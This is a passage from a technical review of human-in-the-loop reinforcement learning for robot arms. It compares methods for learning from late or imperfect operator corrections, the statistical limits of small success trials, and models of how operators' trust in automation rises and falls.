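The difference between 100% and 5% is harder to explain. *ReF-HIL* adapted the public HIL-SERL code to an arm with a different type of force controller and used five new tasks, including routing a two-branched cable. Every method started from the same 20 demonstrations. HIL-SERL succeeded in 16.7% of attempts at pushing a block into position, 6.7% at fitting a gear, 1.7% at unscrewing a cap, and none at inserting a plug or routing the cable.

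Too little training may explain HIL-SERL's low scores. The researchers' own method reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes, but the text doesn't give total training times for the others. If those were equally short, HIL-SERL had less time than its developers needed to train it on most tasks. HIL-SERL also did worse than HG-DAgger on every task, the reverse of the original result. Short training could explain this too, because imitation can produce usable behaviour before a critic has learned much. SiLRI, a reinforcement learning method designed for imperfect corrections, did much better than HIL-SERL on the block and the cap, but it also never inserted the plug or routed the cable. HG-DAgger succeeded in only 5% of attempts at each of those two tasks. The low scores on the plug and cable suggest a problem with the shared conditions as much as with HIL-SERL itself. A fault in adapting the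 code or an unsuitable setting could also have contributed, and the published results can't separate these causes.

Most of the changes that made *ReF-HIL* succeed in 92 to 100% of attempts are to the critic. A second critic learns mainly from successful human work and sets a minimum value for actions like the operator's. Training also lowers the values of up to ten policy actions before each takeover, so that a rescue doesn't raise the value of the mistake that preceded it. If the operator marks a situation as beyond recovery, the critic learns to treat it as a failure. Without these changes, success at cable routing fell from 95% to 47%. The method also restricts the policy to actions fairly close to human ones. This helped on four tasks, but on the gear task the policy did slightly better without it.

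The amount of human help also varies between experiments. Deng and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, from the same university group, both tested HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same model of arm. HIL-SERL succeeded in 85% of attempts in both experiments, but people controlled 30.5% of the training steps in the earlier one and 63.1% in the later one. A claim such as "57% fewer" human takeovers therefore depends on how readily people stepped in during the comparison. A factory has to measure both success and human effort on its own task before it can use either in planning.

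### What a hundred successes can prove

A perfect score in a small trial doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If a policy fails with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

For 100 attempts, the limit is about 3%. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still complete all 100 attempts without a failure in about one test out of 20.

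| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 10 (HIL-SERL's complete shelf) | 26% |
| 20 (SHaRe-RL) | 14% |
| 60 (*ReF-HIL*'s two perfect tasks) | 5% |
| 100 (each HIL-SERL task) | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At a station that makes 1,000 insertions per shift, a 3% failure rate would mean 30 failures per shift. Combining HIL-SERL's 12 tasks gives 1,200 successes and an upper limit of 0.25% on the average failure rate across tasks, but one task could still be much less reliable than the rest.

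The calculation also assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary conditions extensively or test in unstructured surroundings. They moved the circuit board during some attempts and forced grippers open during others, and the policies recovered, but they gave no success rate for these demonstrations. A new batch of parts or a worn gripper could raise the failure rate above any limit calculated in the laboratory.

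The result also does not carry over to a retrained policy, because each update creates a different controller and the count of successes starts again at zero. Gu and colleagues' robot received a new model after every five saved attempts, so no version could have reached 100 successes before the next one replaced it.

### Who made the corrections

These results come from people who knew the equipment well. Luo and colleagues ran the HIL-SERL experiments themselves and do not describe the operators separately. Amin and colleagues used expert operators, and Stranghöner and colleagues describe theirs as skilled. Lin and colleagues write that current systems of this kind need a skilled operator to watch the training continuously. None of the groups reports a trial with production workers or compares operators, so the training time of one to three hours applies to experts.

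Stranghöner and colleagues noticed that even experts using a SpaceMouse usually align a connector in one direction at a time, which makes the path longer. The policy trained to imitate its operator performed about as well as the demonstrations, while the one trained with reinforcement learning learned to align all directions at once. A novice's errors may be harder to overcome, because taking over too late, or keeping control until the part is finished, changes what the critic learns as well as what the policy can copy.

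## Experiments with late, noisy and badly timed corrections

The people who trained HIL-SERL and its successors mostly knew the equipment well, but even experts sometimes correct a robot late or clumsily. To measure how often, Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, each supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while HIL-SERL trained it. Participants controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 runs.

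### When people take over and how well they steer

To judge each step, the researchers trained a reference policy and critic for each task. The critic's estimate *V*\*(*s*) rises as the robot gets closer to success, so recent progress is

*V*\*(*s*ₜ) − *V*\*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ),

the change over the last *k* steps. A rule that predicts human control whenever this number falls below a threshold caught 61% of the steps that people controlled. A rule based on how bad the latest command was caught 45%. Neither can pinpoint a takeover, because people were in control at only 17.5% of the steps that the progress rule flagged and 11.4% of those that the other rule flagged. The pattern may also owe something to the instructions, since the participants followed a protocol of intervening when the robot seemed to be failing or making too little progress.

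An operator who waits for progress to stall will always be somewhat late, because it takes several steps to see that nothing is improving.

The corrections were only somewhat better than the commands they replaced. By the reference critic's estimate, the person's movement beat the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, where chance would give 50%. The researchers also divided the number of steps remaining after a person's movement by the number that would have remained after the best one. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary demonstrations. A small slip near the goal can produce a large ratio. If the best movement leaves two steps and the person's leaves six, the ratio is 3. But the researchers also scored whole takeovers, and 30% of them left the robot farther from success than when they began.

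The reference critic is a trained estimate, so it may undervalue a good route that its own policy never used, such as grasping an object from the left when the policy learned to grasp it from the right. The participants also had to judge depth from two camera views on a screen, and a person standing beside a real arm might do better. Still, the 1.91 for demonstrations suggests that taking over in the middle of an attempt is harder than performing the whole task.

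### Rewarding a correction without rewarding the error

Copying every correction is a poor idea if four in ten are no better than what the robot was doing. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, instead treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus *b* to the reward for every step that a person controls, so the policy tries similar movements and learns from the task's own reward whether they work.

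With a single critic, this bonus can teach the robot to make errors that lead to a takeover. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.97 and a particular error always leads to a 20-step takeover. Once the policy has begun to copy the operator's movements, the critic values the start of the takeover at about 1.5, the discounted sum of the 20 bonuses, before counting any reward for the task. The update rule passes nearly all of that value back to the error just before it. If finishing the task earns a reward of 1, the error then has a higher estimated value than success.

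Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic, *Q*_TD, learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, *Q*_Opt, guides the policy and learns towards

*r* + *b* + *γQ*_TD(*s*′, *a*′).

The estimate of future reward comes from the task critic, which is trained without the bonus. The bonus therefore adds 0.1 to the value of each corrected step and nothing to the value of the error before the takeover. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps earn the bonus and the two critics converge. In simulation, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with one critic got worse as the bonus rose.

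Four people then trained six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL reached the highest success rates, and HIL-SERL learned almost nothing in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On a real two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after 17 takeovers. The best competing method never succeeded, despite 36 takeovers. On a pouring task, the success rates were 70% for Q-OIL and 30% for its competitor, but each had only ten attempts, so the gap could be due to chance.

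Even without a bonus, a rescue can lead the critic to overvalue the preceding error, as long takeovers can in HIL-SERL. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured this on five real tasks. For the stretches where the robot had gone wrong before a successful rescue, they compared the critic's estimates with the discounted reward that followed. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated this reward on all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11. The true overestimate is probably larger, because the operator's help contributed to the reward.

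PACT uses a model of task progress to find the stretch of steps that went wrong. If the critic rates the policy's command at the moment of takeover above the operator's, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets for that stretch. The target for the last step is reduced by the full difference, and the target for the first by only about 5% of it. Average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%.

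PACT depends on the operator's first command being better than the one it replaces. Teegavarapu and colleagues' results suggest that it often isn't, and that the first moments after a handover may be the worst time to judge an operator. PACT's success on five tasks indicates that the first command is better often enough to help, at least with the people who trained it.

### Late takeovers on a simulated humanoid

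Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tested how late intervention alone affects training. They used HG-DAgger, which imitates the commands people give during takeovers, to train a simulated humanoid to move without falling. A humanoid is too hard for a person to steer, so a program made the corrections using an expert policy. The program added up the difference between the robot's commands and the expert's over a recent window and took over when the total passed a threshold, so a higher threshold made it intervene later.

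| Takeovers in the training data | Reward | Early endings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average delay | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| Late | 3,343 | 6.69 |

All three data sets contained the same amount of expert data. With late takeovers, the robot earned 20% less reward, and its runs ended early, typically in a fall, about three times as often. Late data contain many examples of saving a robot about to fall but few of correcting the initial small lean.

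Zhu and colleagues then had people supervise simulated cars, and the supervisors delayed without being told to. Sometimes they didn't react in time. Other times they saw the car making a slow mistake and waited to see whether it would recover, or took over when a crash was already unavoidable.

### Learning from how late the operator was

Expert Intervention Learning marks a fixed stretch before each takeover as bad, which works poorly when delays vary. Zhu and colleagues' alternative, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the operator afterwards how late each takeover was, on a scale of four:

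1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. It would have crashed within ten steps.
3. It needed help immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the operator couldn't prevent a crash.

The method uses these answers to train a cost model *c*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how bad an action is. It compares stretches of driving in pairs. If an operator who tolerated errors up to level 3 took over at the end of stretch *i*, the stretch's total cost must have exceeded 3. If an operator who tolerated errors only up to level 2 let stretch *j* pass, that stretch's total must have been below 2, so stretch *i* was worse. When the operator who let a stretch pass was the more tolerant one, the comparison is inconclusive and the method leaves the pair out.

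Training adjusts the costs so that the worse stretch gets the higher total. The model's probability that *i* is worse than *j* is

*P* = e^(*C*ᵢ) / (e^(*C*ᵢ) + e^(*C*ⱼ)),

where *C* is the sum of the estimated costs over a stretch. With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. An action that is equally common in good and bad stretches can't explain the difference between them, so over many comparisons the cost should settle on the actions that can.

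A few thousand comparisons don't constrain the model enough, so the researchers added a second training task. They added random errors to the expert's actions and trained the model to output the size of each error. They then trained the final policy to lower the estimated cost of its actions in every recorded situation and to imitate the expert's commands where those exist.

| Result with people supervising | HG-DAgger | Expert Intervention Learning | LfDI |
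| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway: distance travelled | 510 | 130 | 928 |
| Highway: runs ending early | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout: drives completed | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: runs ending early | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection: drives completed | 52% | 48% | 51% |
| Intersection: runs ending early | 45% | 44% | 40% |

A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. LfDI's advantage was largest on the highway, where it had over 2,200 takeovers to learn from, and negligible at the intersection. When the researchers replaced the operators' own answers about lateness with the level the researchers had requested in advance, the share of highway runs that ended early rose from 34% to 58%. When LfDI did not learn from random errors, 99% of highway runs ended early.

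A factory could collect such labels with little effort by asking the operator one question after each takeover. However, operators may be reluctant to report that they reacted late if a supervisor can see their answers.

### When waiting gave better training data

*TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. The researchers trained a simulated robot to open a drawer, grasp an object and place it, then changed the object's pose so that the grasp no longer worked. A scripted expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the attempt, and the researchers retrained the policy on the steps the expert controlled. The retrained policy succeeded in 42% of attempts when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80.

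But "immediately" here means at the start of the attempt, before the robot has made any mistake. The policy could already open the drawer, so an expert who took over at the start gave many commands for a part of the task that needed no correction. An expert who took over at step 80 was about to demonstrate the grasp. For Zhu and colleagues, a prompt takeover comes just after an error begins, which is closer to step 80 than to step 0.

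The fixed amount of expert data makes waiting to take over more valuable. If an attempt takes 200 steps and the limit is 1,000 expert commands, taking over at the start yields five examples of the grasp, while taking over at step 80 yields about eight. Without a limit, early takeovers would include the same grasps, and their main drawback would be the operator's time.

TimelyDAgger's own comparisons also provide evidence against late takeovers. In the paper's main experiment, a program imitated a human supervisor by taking over only after a failure. On the drawer task with the changed object pose, the policy trained on these late rescues succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 42% for one trained on complete demonstrations and 66% for one trained with the researchers' timing method. The share of the expert's work that went into the behaviour the policy lacked was 13% with late rescues,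 25% with complete demonstrations and 37% with the timing method. Training on late rescues did worse than training on complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and policy.

The two studies therefore agree more than they appear to from their headline numbers. The useful moment to correct the robot is shortly before or just after it reaches the part it can't do, and when that happens depends on the task. A humanoid can begin to lose its balance at any step, so it has no long, safe opening phase in which an expert's commands would be wasted, and waiting makes the error larger. In the drawer task, the trouble always starts at the same stage.

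TimelyDAgger tries to find this moment automatically. It monitors signals inside the policy's network and calls the expert when they differ from those in successful demonstrations by more than a threshold. After each takeover, it lowers the threshold if the expert began by undoing the robot's last movement, because the call came too late. It raises the threshold if the policy would have given much the same commands as the expert, because the call came too early.

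Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that picked up a cable, passed it between two grippers and plugged it into a board that had moved. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate, followed by takeovers after failure and then complete demonstrations. Takeovers after failure beat complete demonstrations probably because the hard part came at the very end, after a long stretch that the policy could already manage. The results come from selected runs of 30 consecutive trials, so they are weaker evidence than the simulations.

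The Pohang insertion arm resembles this case. Its policy handles only the insertion, so if an operator took over as the cable touched the rim, nearly all their commands would be for the difficult part.

### Showing operators what the robot is about to do

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace, so they do not have to guess its next movement. The policy plans 30 commands at a time and replans after every ten. The robot executes 20 commands per second, so the display shows up to 1.5 s ahead and changes every half second. If it shows the gripper reaching the wrong place in one second, an operator who reacts in 0.4 s can take over before it gets there.

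The robot carries out only the first third of each previewed plan before replacing it, so an operator may step in to prevent an error that the next plan would have avoided. The preview also shows only the gripper, so operators can't see from it that a cable is about to slip.

During a takeover, the policy continues to plan, although the robot doesn't follow its plans. The researchers' method, PHIL, pairs each rejected plan *A*⁻ with the movements *A*⁺ that the robot actually made from the same position. Training then reduces

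−log *σ*(*β*[*ℓ*(*A*⁻) − *ℓ*(*A*⁺)]),

where *ℓ* is the policy's imitation error for a sequence of movements, *σ* is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how sharply the method separates the two. The loss falls as the policy comes to fit the operator's movements better than its own rejected plan. Only the plan on display when the operator lets go counts as accepted. An operator who keeps control longer than necessary would therefore label perfectly good plans as bad.

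With a policy trained from scratch, PHIL succeeded in 70% of attempts on average, compared with 44% for HG-DAgger. With a large pretrained policy, the averages were 77% and 58%. PHIL and HG-DAgger differed in both the timing of the corrections and the training method, so Jiang and colleagues ran a further test to separate the two. It covered four tasks, with five episodes of corrections for each policy and 25 attempts per result.

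| Task | Imitation: late / early / mixed | PHIL: late / early / mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a banana | 56 / 56 / 60% | 48 / 56 / 16% |
| Folding a towel | 48 / 40 / 52% | 36 / 68 / 20% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24 / 28 / 36% | 24 / 52 / 0% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20 / 36 / 60% | 16 / 40 / 12% |
| Average | 37 / 40 / 52% | 31 / 54 / 12% |

Operators without the headset gave the "late" corrections, stepping in when an error occurred or seemed likely, and operators with the preview gave the "early" ones. With plain imitation, early corrections hardly helped on average. A mixture of three late episodes and two early ones did better than either kind alone, averaging 52%, about the same as PHIL's best result. A policy that still makes mistakes needs examples of avoiding errors and of recovering from them, and a mixture contains both.

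PHIL did far worse with the mixture than with either kind alone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the benefit of mixing depends on the training method, but they don't identify the cause. Real operators are likely to correct a robot in different ways. Imitation can handle that variety, but a factory that used PHIL would have to make sure that all its operators gave corrections in the same way, which is a serious practical weakness.

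Policies trained on late corrections also often made recovery movements when nothing was wrong, such as backing away from an object they were about to grasp correctly. In successful attempts, policies trained on early corrections made these movements about a tenth as often. On a production line, these movements would slow production even if the success rate stayed the same.

### Trusting operators where they are consistent

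Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, observed that the same operator can be reliable in one part of a task and erratic in another. When people hung a decorative knot on a hook, they picked it up in much the same way each time, but their movements near the hook varied widely. The paper's method, SiLRI, imitates people closely where they are consistent and otherwise relies on its critic.

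SiLRI fits a model of the operator's behaviour that predicts an average command and a spread for each situation. The policy may differ from the average by an amount that grows with the spread. Its training loss is

[−*Q*(*s*, *π*(*s*)) + *λ*(*s*)‖*π*(*s*) − *β*(*s*)‖²] / (*λ*(*s*) + 1),

where *π*(*s*) is the policy's command, *β*(*s*) is the operator's average command and *λ*(*s*) is the weight of imitation in that situation. A separate network raises *λ* when the policy strays beyond the permitted difference and lowers it otherwise. At *λ* = 1, imitation and the critic have equal weight. In a cabinet-opening task, *λ* rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, which gives imitation 23% of the weight.

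SiLRI succeeded in all 15 test attempts at hanging the knot, HG-DAgger in eight and HIL-SERL in none. HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% during training as poor corrections accumulated. When the researchers moved a rubbish bin just as the robot reached for its lid, SiLRI still closed the lid in 93% of attempts, compared with 33% for HIL-SERL and 7% for HG-DAgger.

Another SiLRI experiment compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on a task of pushing a T-shaped block with the robot. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. In the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI's success rate held at about 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with much more variation. Because there was only one operator at each skill level, the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from other differences between the two people or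 the training runs.

SiLRI would treat an operator's corrections as reliable if they were consistent, even if they were wrong. If an operator always brought a cable to the hole at the same bad angle, SiLRI would hold the policy close to that angle. The method is therefore better suited to unsteady corrections than to habitual mistakes. It also failed on two of the *ReF-HIL* tasks, so it isn't a general solution.

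Zhao, Jin and colleagues used the same written takeover procedure for every method they compared, because intervening at every small mistake had made training less efficient. The operator completes the first three to five attempts, then lets the robot explore until time runs out, even after a serious deviation. If the robot deviates twice at the same place, the operator steps in where the deviation begins. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers admit that people can't follow this procedure strictly. It would also be hard to use in production, where letting the robot explore may ruin a part.

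### Jumps when control changes hands

Some bad corrections come from the input device. A SpaceMouse sends only movements, so the arm stays where it is when nobody touches the device. A glove or motion-capture suit usually sends a complete pose, which the robot moves to match when the operator takes over. If the robot's finger is bent by 60 degrees around a screwdriver and the operator's is bent by only 20, the robot's finger would snap open by 40 degrees at takeover, and the robot could drop the tool.

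The system in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) prevents this by using only the glove's movement since the takeover. If the robot's finger is at 60 degrees and the operator's is at 20 when the operator takes over, the robot's finger stays at 60, then moves to 70 when the operator bends theirs to 30. Because the two hands no longer match, the operator has to watch the robot's fingers to control them, rather than rely on the feel of their own.

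*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) keeps complete poses but first moves the robot back to an earlier position and has the operator match its pose. Software then blends the policy's hand command into the operator's over two seconds. This is partly to protect the training data, because a mismatch would otherwise fill the start of each correction with movements that only align the two hands. Two seconds is acceptable for collecting data but far too slow to prevent an imminent collision, so such a robot needs a separate way to stop.

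Smoother handovers from policy to operator can improve the policies trained on the corrections. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines the operator's correction with the policy's command so that the robot's hand doesn't jump at takeover. On three long tasks for two-handed robots, policies trained on these corrections outperformed those trained on ordinary takeovers by 19% on average.

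Handing control back to the robot can also go wrong. *AutoIntervene* (2026) tested automatic handovers from robot to operator and back while a robot opened the lid of a box. LazyDAgger, an earlier method, left the operator in control after the problem was solved because the policy's commands still differed from the operator's. A system can also return control too soon, then take it away again moments later. AutoIntervene uses camera images to detect when the robot needs help and a separate check of the policy's planned actions to determine when it can resume.

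### The awkward start of a takeover

Operators need time to get used to the robot's position even when its commands are smoothed. *ROVE* uses a humanoid whose body and hands have 50 controlled dimensions. The robot pauses while an operator in a motion-capture suit matches its pose, and a filter smooths the switch to human control. Even so, skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling a hand back. The paper calls this stage adaptation and distinguishes it from recovery, when the operator makes real progress.

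ROVE gives each step a reward of −1 and applies a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation stage, so that the recovery doesn't give the adaptation before it a high value. If an operator takes 60 steps to adapt and another 100 to finish the task, the start of the recovery is worth −100 and the start of the takeover about −660. If the penalty were applied at the moment of takeover instead, the first hesitant movements would be worth about −160 and would look like a reasonable way to recover.

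ROVE also skews the critic's estimates towards the better outcomes in its data by penalising estimates that are too low more heavily than those that are too high. If half the recoveries from some position are worth −100 and half −300, an ordinary critic learns the average, −200. With a penalty ratio of nine to one, the estimate would be −120. The policy then learns mainly from movements that did well compared with this higher estimate.

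Over three rounds of data collection and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% for putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every takeover in full, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained without corrections. The robot it trained often hesitated, much as the operators had.

The evidence for the exact placement of the penalty is weaker. The standard version succeeded 80% of the time on the whiteboard, compared with 50% for the version with the penalty at the start of the takeover, but the second version also estimated values over a much longer horizon. With the same horizon, the rates were 65% and 50%, or 13 and 10 successes in 20 attempts each, a difference that chance could easily explain.

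### Scripted experts and real operators

The clearest experiments on timing used programs as experts. Zhu and colleagues varied lateness only on the humanoid, and Zhao, Li and colleagues used scripted experts in all their simulations. With a program, researchers can change only the delay, but its corrections are far better than those of the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study. The supervisor in the TimelyDAgger experiments took over only after failure and may be slower than an attentive person. If so, the experiments exaggerate the harm from human timing.

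The choice of simulated supervisor can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ran six methods with three simulated supervisors and compared the rankings with results from four real people. A supervisor that reacted to single bad commands favoured HG-DAgger, and one that intervened at random improved HIL-SERL's results. The supervisor that reacted to stalled progress ranked all six methods in the same order as the real people did. This match may not carry over to other work, because the researchers had fitted that supervisor to people doing the same kinds of simulated tasks.

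When the simulated expert was perfect, most methods learned quickly and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead grew as the expert's corrections got worse. A factory that chose its training method from tests with a perfect scripted expert could easily pick one that fails when its own staff give the corrections.

Most experiments with people have had very few participants. Teegavarapu and colleagues used one person for their three single-arm real-robot tasks, and SiLRI's test of skill used two. Nobody in these studies supervised a robot through a full shift. Zhu and colleagues made their scripted expert slower as the policy improved, to imitate a supervisor whose attention falls as trust grows, but they assumed that change and did not measure it.

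## Experiments on how operators come to trust or distrust a machine

Zhu and colleagues assumed that a supervisor's attention fades as trust grows. If so, it matters how quickly trust grows and what makes it fall. Psychologists began to measure this in simulated process plants, and the best-known experiments date from the 1990s. The controllers in those plants were ordinary programs with no learned parts, but the operators, like the supervisor of a robot arm, had to choose between leaving the machine in control and taking over.

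### The pasteurisation plant

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the milk pasteurisation plant from Muir and Moray's (1996) experiment and repeated the experiment twice. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve that sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output tank, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the vat. The operator always controls the heater manually, but can either type in flow rates for the pump or choose an automatic mode that matches its flow to the incoming milk.

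In the rebuilt plant, the pump delivered exactly the requested flow, 10% too much, or an amount that varied randomly around the request with a standard deviation of 2%. The flow display could be accurate, 10% too high or randomly wrong. Operators worked through all nine combinations and rated their trust after every run by marking a line.

These famous experiments had very few participants, whose use of automation varied widely. Muir and Moray's six engineering students used the automatic pump about 12% of the time. In Jieun Lee's first replication, nine students kept the plant running throughout and used the pump 64% of the time. In the second, ten engineering students used it 27% of the time. Most runs in the first replication must have been almost entirely automatic or almost entirely manual, because the standard deviation in most conditions was about 46 percentage points, close to the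 largest possible for an average of 64%.

### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Moray built a similar plant in 1992. Operators could set each of its two pumps and its heater to manual or automatic. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. The experimenters introduced pump faults at trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

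A fault affects trust most strongly right away, but some of the effect appears over the following trials. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, report that trust recovers gradually after a temporary fault. With a lasting fault, trust keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Trust may not recover fully even when the machine does. Lee and See suggest that people who have switched to manual control can no longer see the automatic controller work, so they have no evidence that it has improved.

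A fault's predictability can matter more than its size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error. Jieun Lee's results partly support this. In the first replication, average trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, while a constant display error made no statistically clear difference. On the cable arm, an operator can allow for a tip that always lands 1 mm to the left, but not for one that lands 0.5 mm off in a different direction each time.

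In the second replication, a pump that always delivered 10% too much lowered the average production score from 90 to 84 without a detectable effect on trust. A display with random errors lowered trust, but production was about as high as when the pump worked correctly. Operators seem to have judged the pump largely by what they could see on the screen rather than by its effect on production. With only ten operators, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the pump fault on trust.

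Lee and See report that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar, independent ones. A single trust score for a robot may therefore be too coarse. An operator can trust an arm to solder but not to insert a cable, or trust it to handle the cable but not to move safely near their hands.

### Trust minus self-confidence

A person who distrusts a machine may still leave it in control if they trust themselves even less. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) tested how people responded to faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. They switched to manual when automatic control became impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected manual control. Most kept controlling the process by hand, even when this led to catastrophic failure.

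Later work by the same researchers found that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and automatic control when it was the other way round. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned this into a model. Leaving out random variation, trust after trial *n* is

*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₙ₋₁ + *sB*ₙ,

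where *B*ₙ is how capable the operator currently believes the automation to be and *s* is how quickly trust follows that belief. Self-confidence changes in the same way, based on the operator's belief about their own ability. The operator takes over when trust minus self-confidence falls below −*θ* and hands back control when it rises above *θ*.

Suppose trust is 0.90, self-confidence stays at 0.70, and a fault lowers the automation's apparent capability to 0.20. With Gao and Lee's values of *s* = 0.5 and *θ* = 0.27, trust falls to 0.55 after one trial. Trust minus self-confidence is then −0.15, which is still above −*θ*, so the operator leaves the automation on. After a second trial, trust is 0.375 and the difference is −0.325, so the operator takes over.

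If a repair then raises the apparent capability to 1, trust climbs over five trials to 0.69, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. The operator hands back control only at the last value, whereas the fault caused a takeover after two trials. This assumes the operator can see that the automation is working again. If its performance is visible only when it is in control, the return may take much longer. This can also explain why people settle into almost entirely automatic or almost entirely manual control.

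Gao and Lee compared the model with the behaviour of 24 people running a simulated juice plant. It accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how they used the automation across four conditions. The researchers chose the parameters partly by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these figures overstate how well the model would predict new operators. In one condition, the model accounted for 79% of the variance when trust changed gradually, 77% when trust followed belief instantly, and 6% without the threshold. So the model mainly captures that people don't switch until the difference is large enough. The ratings collected after faults are better evidence that trust changes gradually.

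The difference between trust and self-confidence predicted reliance on automation much less well in Jieun Lee's second replication. Operators used the automatic pump about a quarter of the time when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and about a third of the time when their trust was higher. Each of the ten operators contributed nine pairs of ratings, so personal habits may have obscured the effect. The earlier statistical models of pasteurisation-plant operators had explained 60 to 86% of the variance in reliance, but they also included each person's general bias and previous choices. A factory that has only an operator's current ratings would predict takeovers less well.

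### Updating trust step by step

The supervisor of a robot can't fill in a questionnaire after every movement. Xu and Dudek (2015), in *OPTIMo*, instead estimate trust from the robot's performance and the person's takeovers, along with any ratings the person does give. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out the equations. The expected trust at step *k* is

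*t*ₖ = *t*ₖ₋₁ + *b* + *wp*ₖ + *v*(*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁).

Here *p*ₖ is the robot's performance, *b* is a drift that differs between people, *w* is the weight of current performance, and *v* is the weight of a change in performance. Actual trust may be somewhat higher or lower than this value.

A later model by Guo and Yang keeps a count of good and bad experiences. Trust is

*t* = *α*/(*α* + *β*),

and each success adds an amount to *α*, while each failure adds a usually larger amount to *β*.

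The table follows both models through three successes, a failure and three more successes. The illustrative values for OPTIMo are *b* = −0.06, *w* = 0.08 and *v* = 0.10. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the sequence is assumed to follow an earlier success. The counting model starts with *α* = 3 and *β* = 2, and adds 1 for a success and 2 for a failure.

| Event | Trust in OPTIMo | Trust in the counting model |
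| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Success | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Success | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Failure | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Success | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Success | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Success | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Trust drops sharply after a failure in both models, but it recovers faster in OPTIMo, where the next success also counts as an improvement and restores most of the loss. In the counting model, trust takes six successes to return to 0.75. That model also becomes less sensitive with experience. After 30 successes, trust is 0.94 and one failure lowers it by only 0.05, a third of the drop in the table.

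OPTIMo then adjusts its estimate based on what the person does. Suppose the person's trust after the failure is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the probability of a takeover is 77% at the lower level and 23% at the higher one. If the person takes over, the lower level becomes more likely, and the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.39. If the person doesn't take over, it rises to 0.61.

Inferring trust from takeovers works only if people take over because they distrust the robot, not for some other reason. Guo and Yang's model avoids this problem by using the robot's performance record and each person's own trust ratings. In a comparison on existing data, it predicted trust better than OPTIMo or Lee and Moray's model. However, it requires those ratings to learn how strongly each person reacts to the robot's performance.

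### Do failures weigh more than successes?

In Lee and Moray's plant, a fault lowered trust much more than a success raised it. Part of that difference may come from the scale, since an operator who rates a pump 8 out of 10 can raise the rating by only two points but lower it by seven. The faults also came after many trials without one, so they were surprising.

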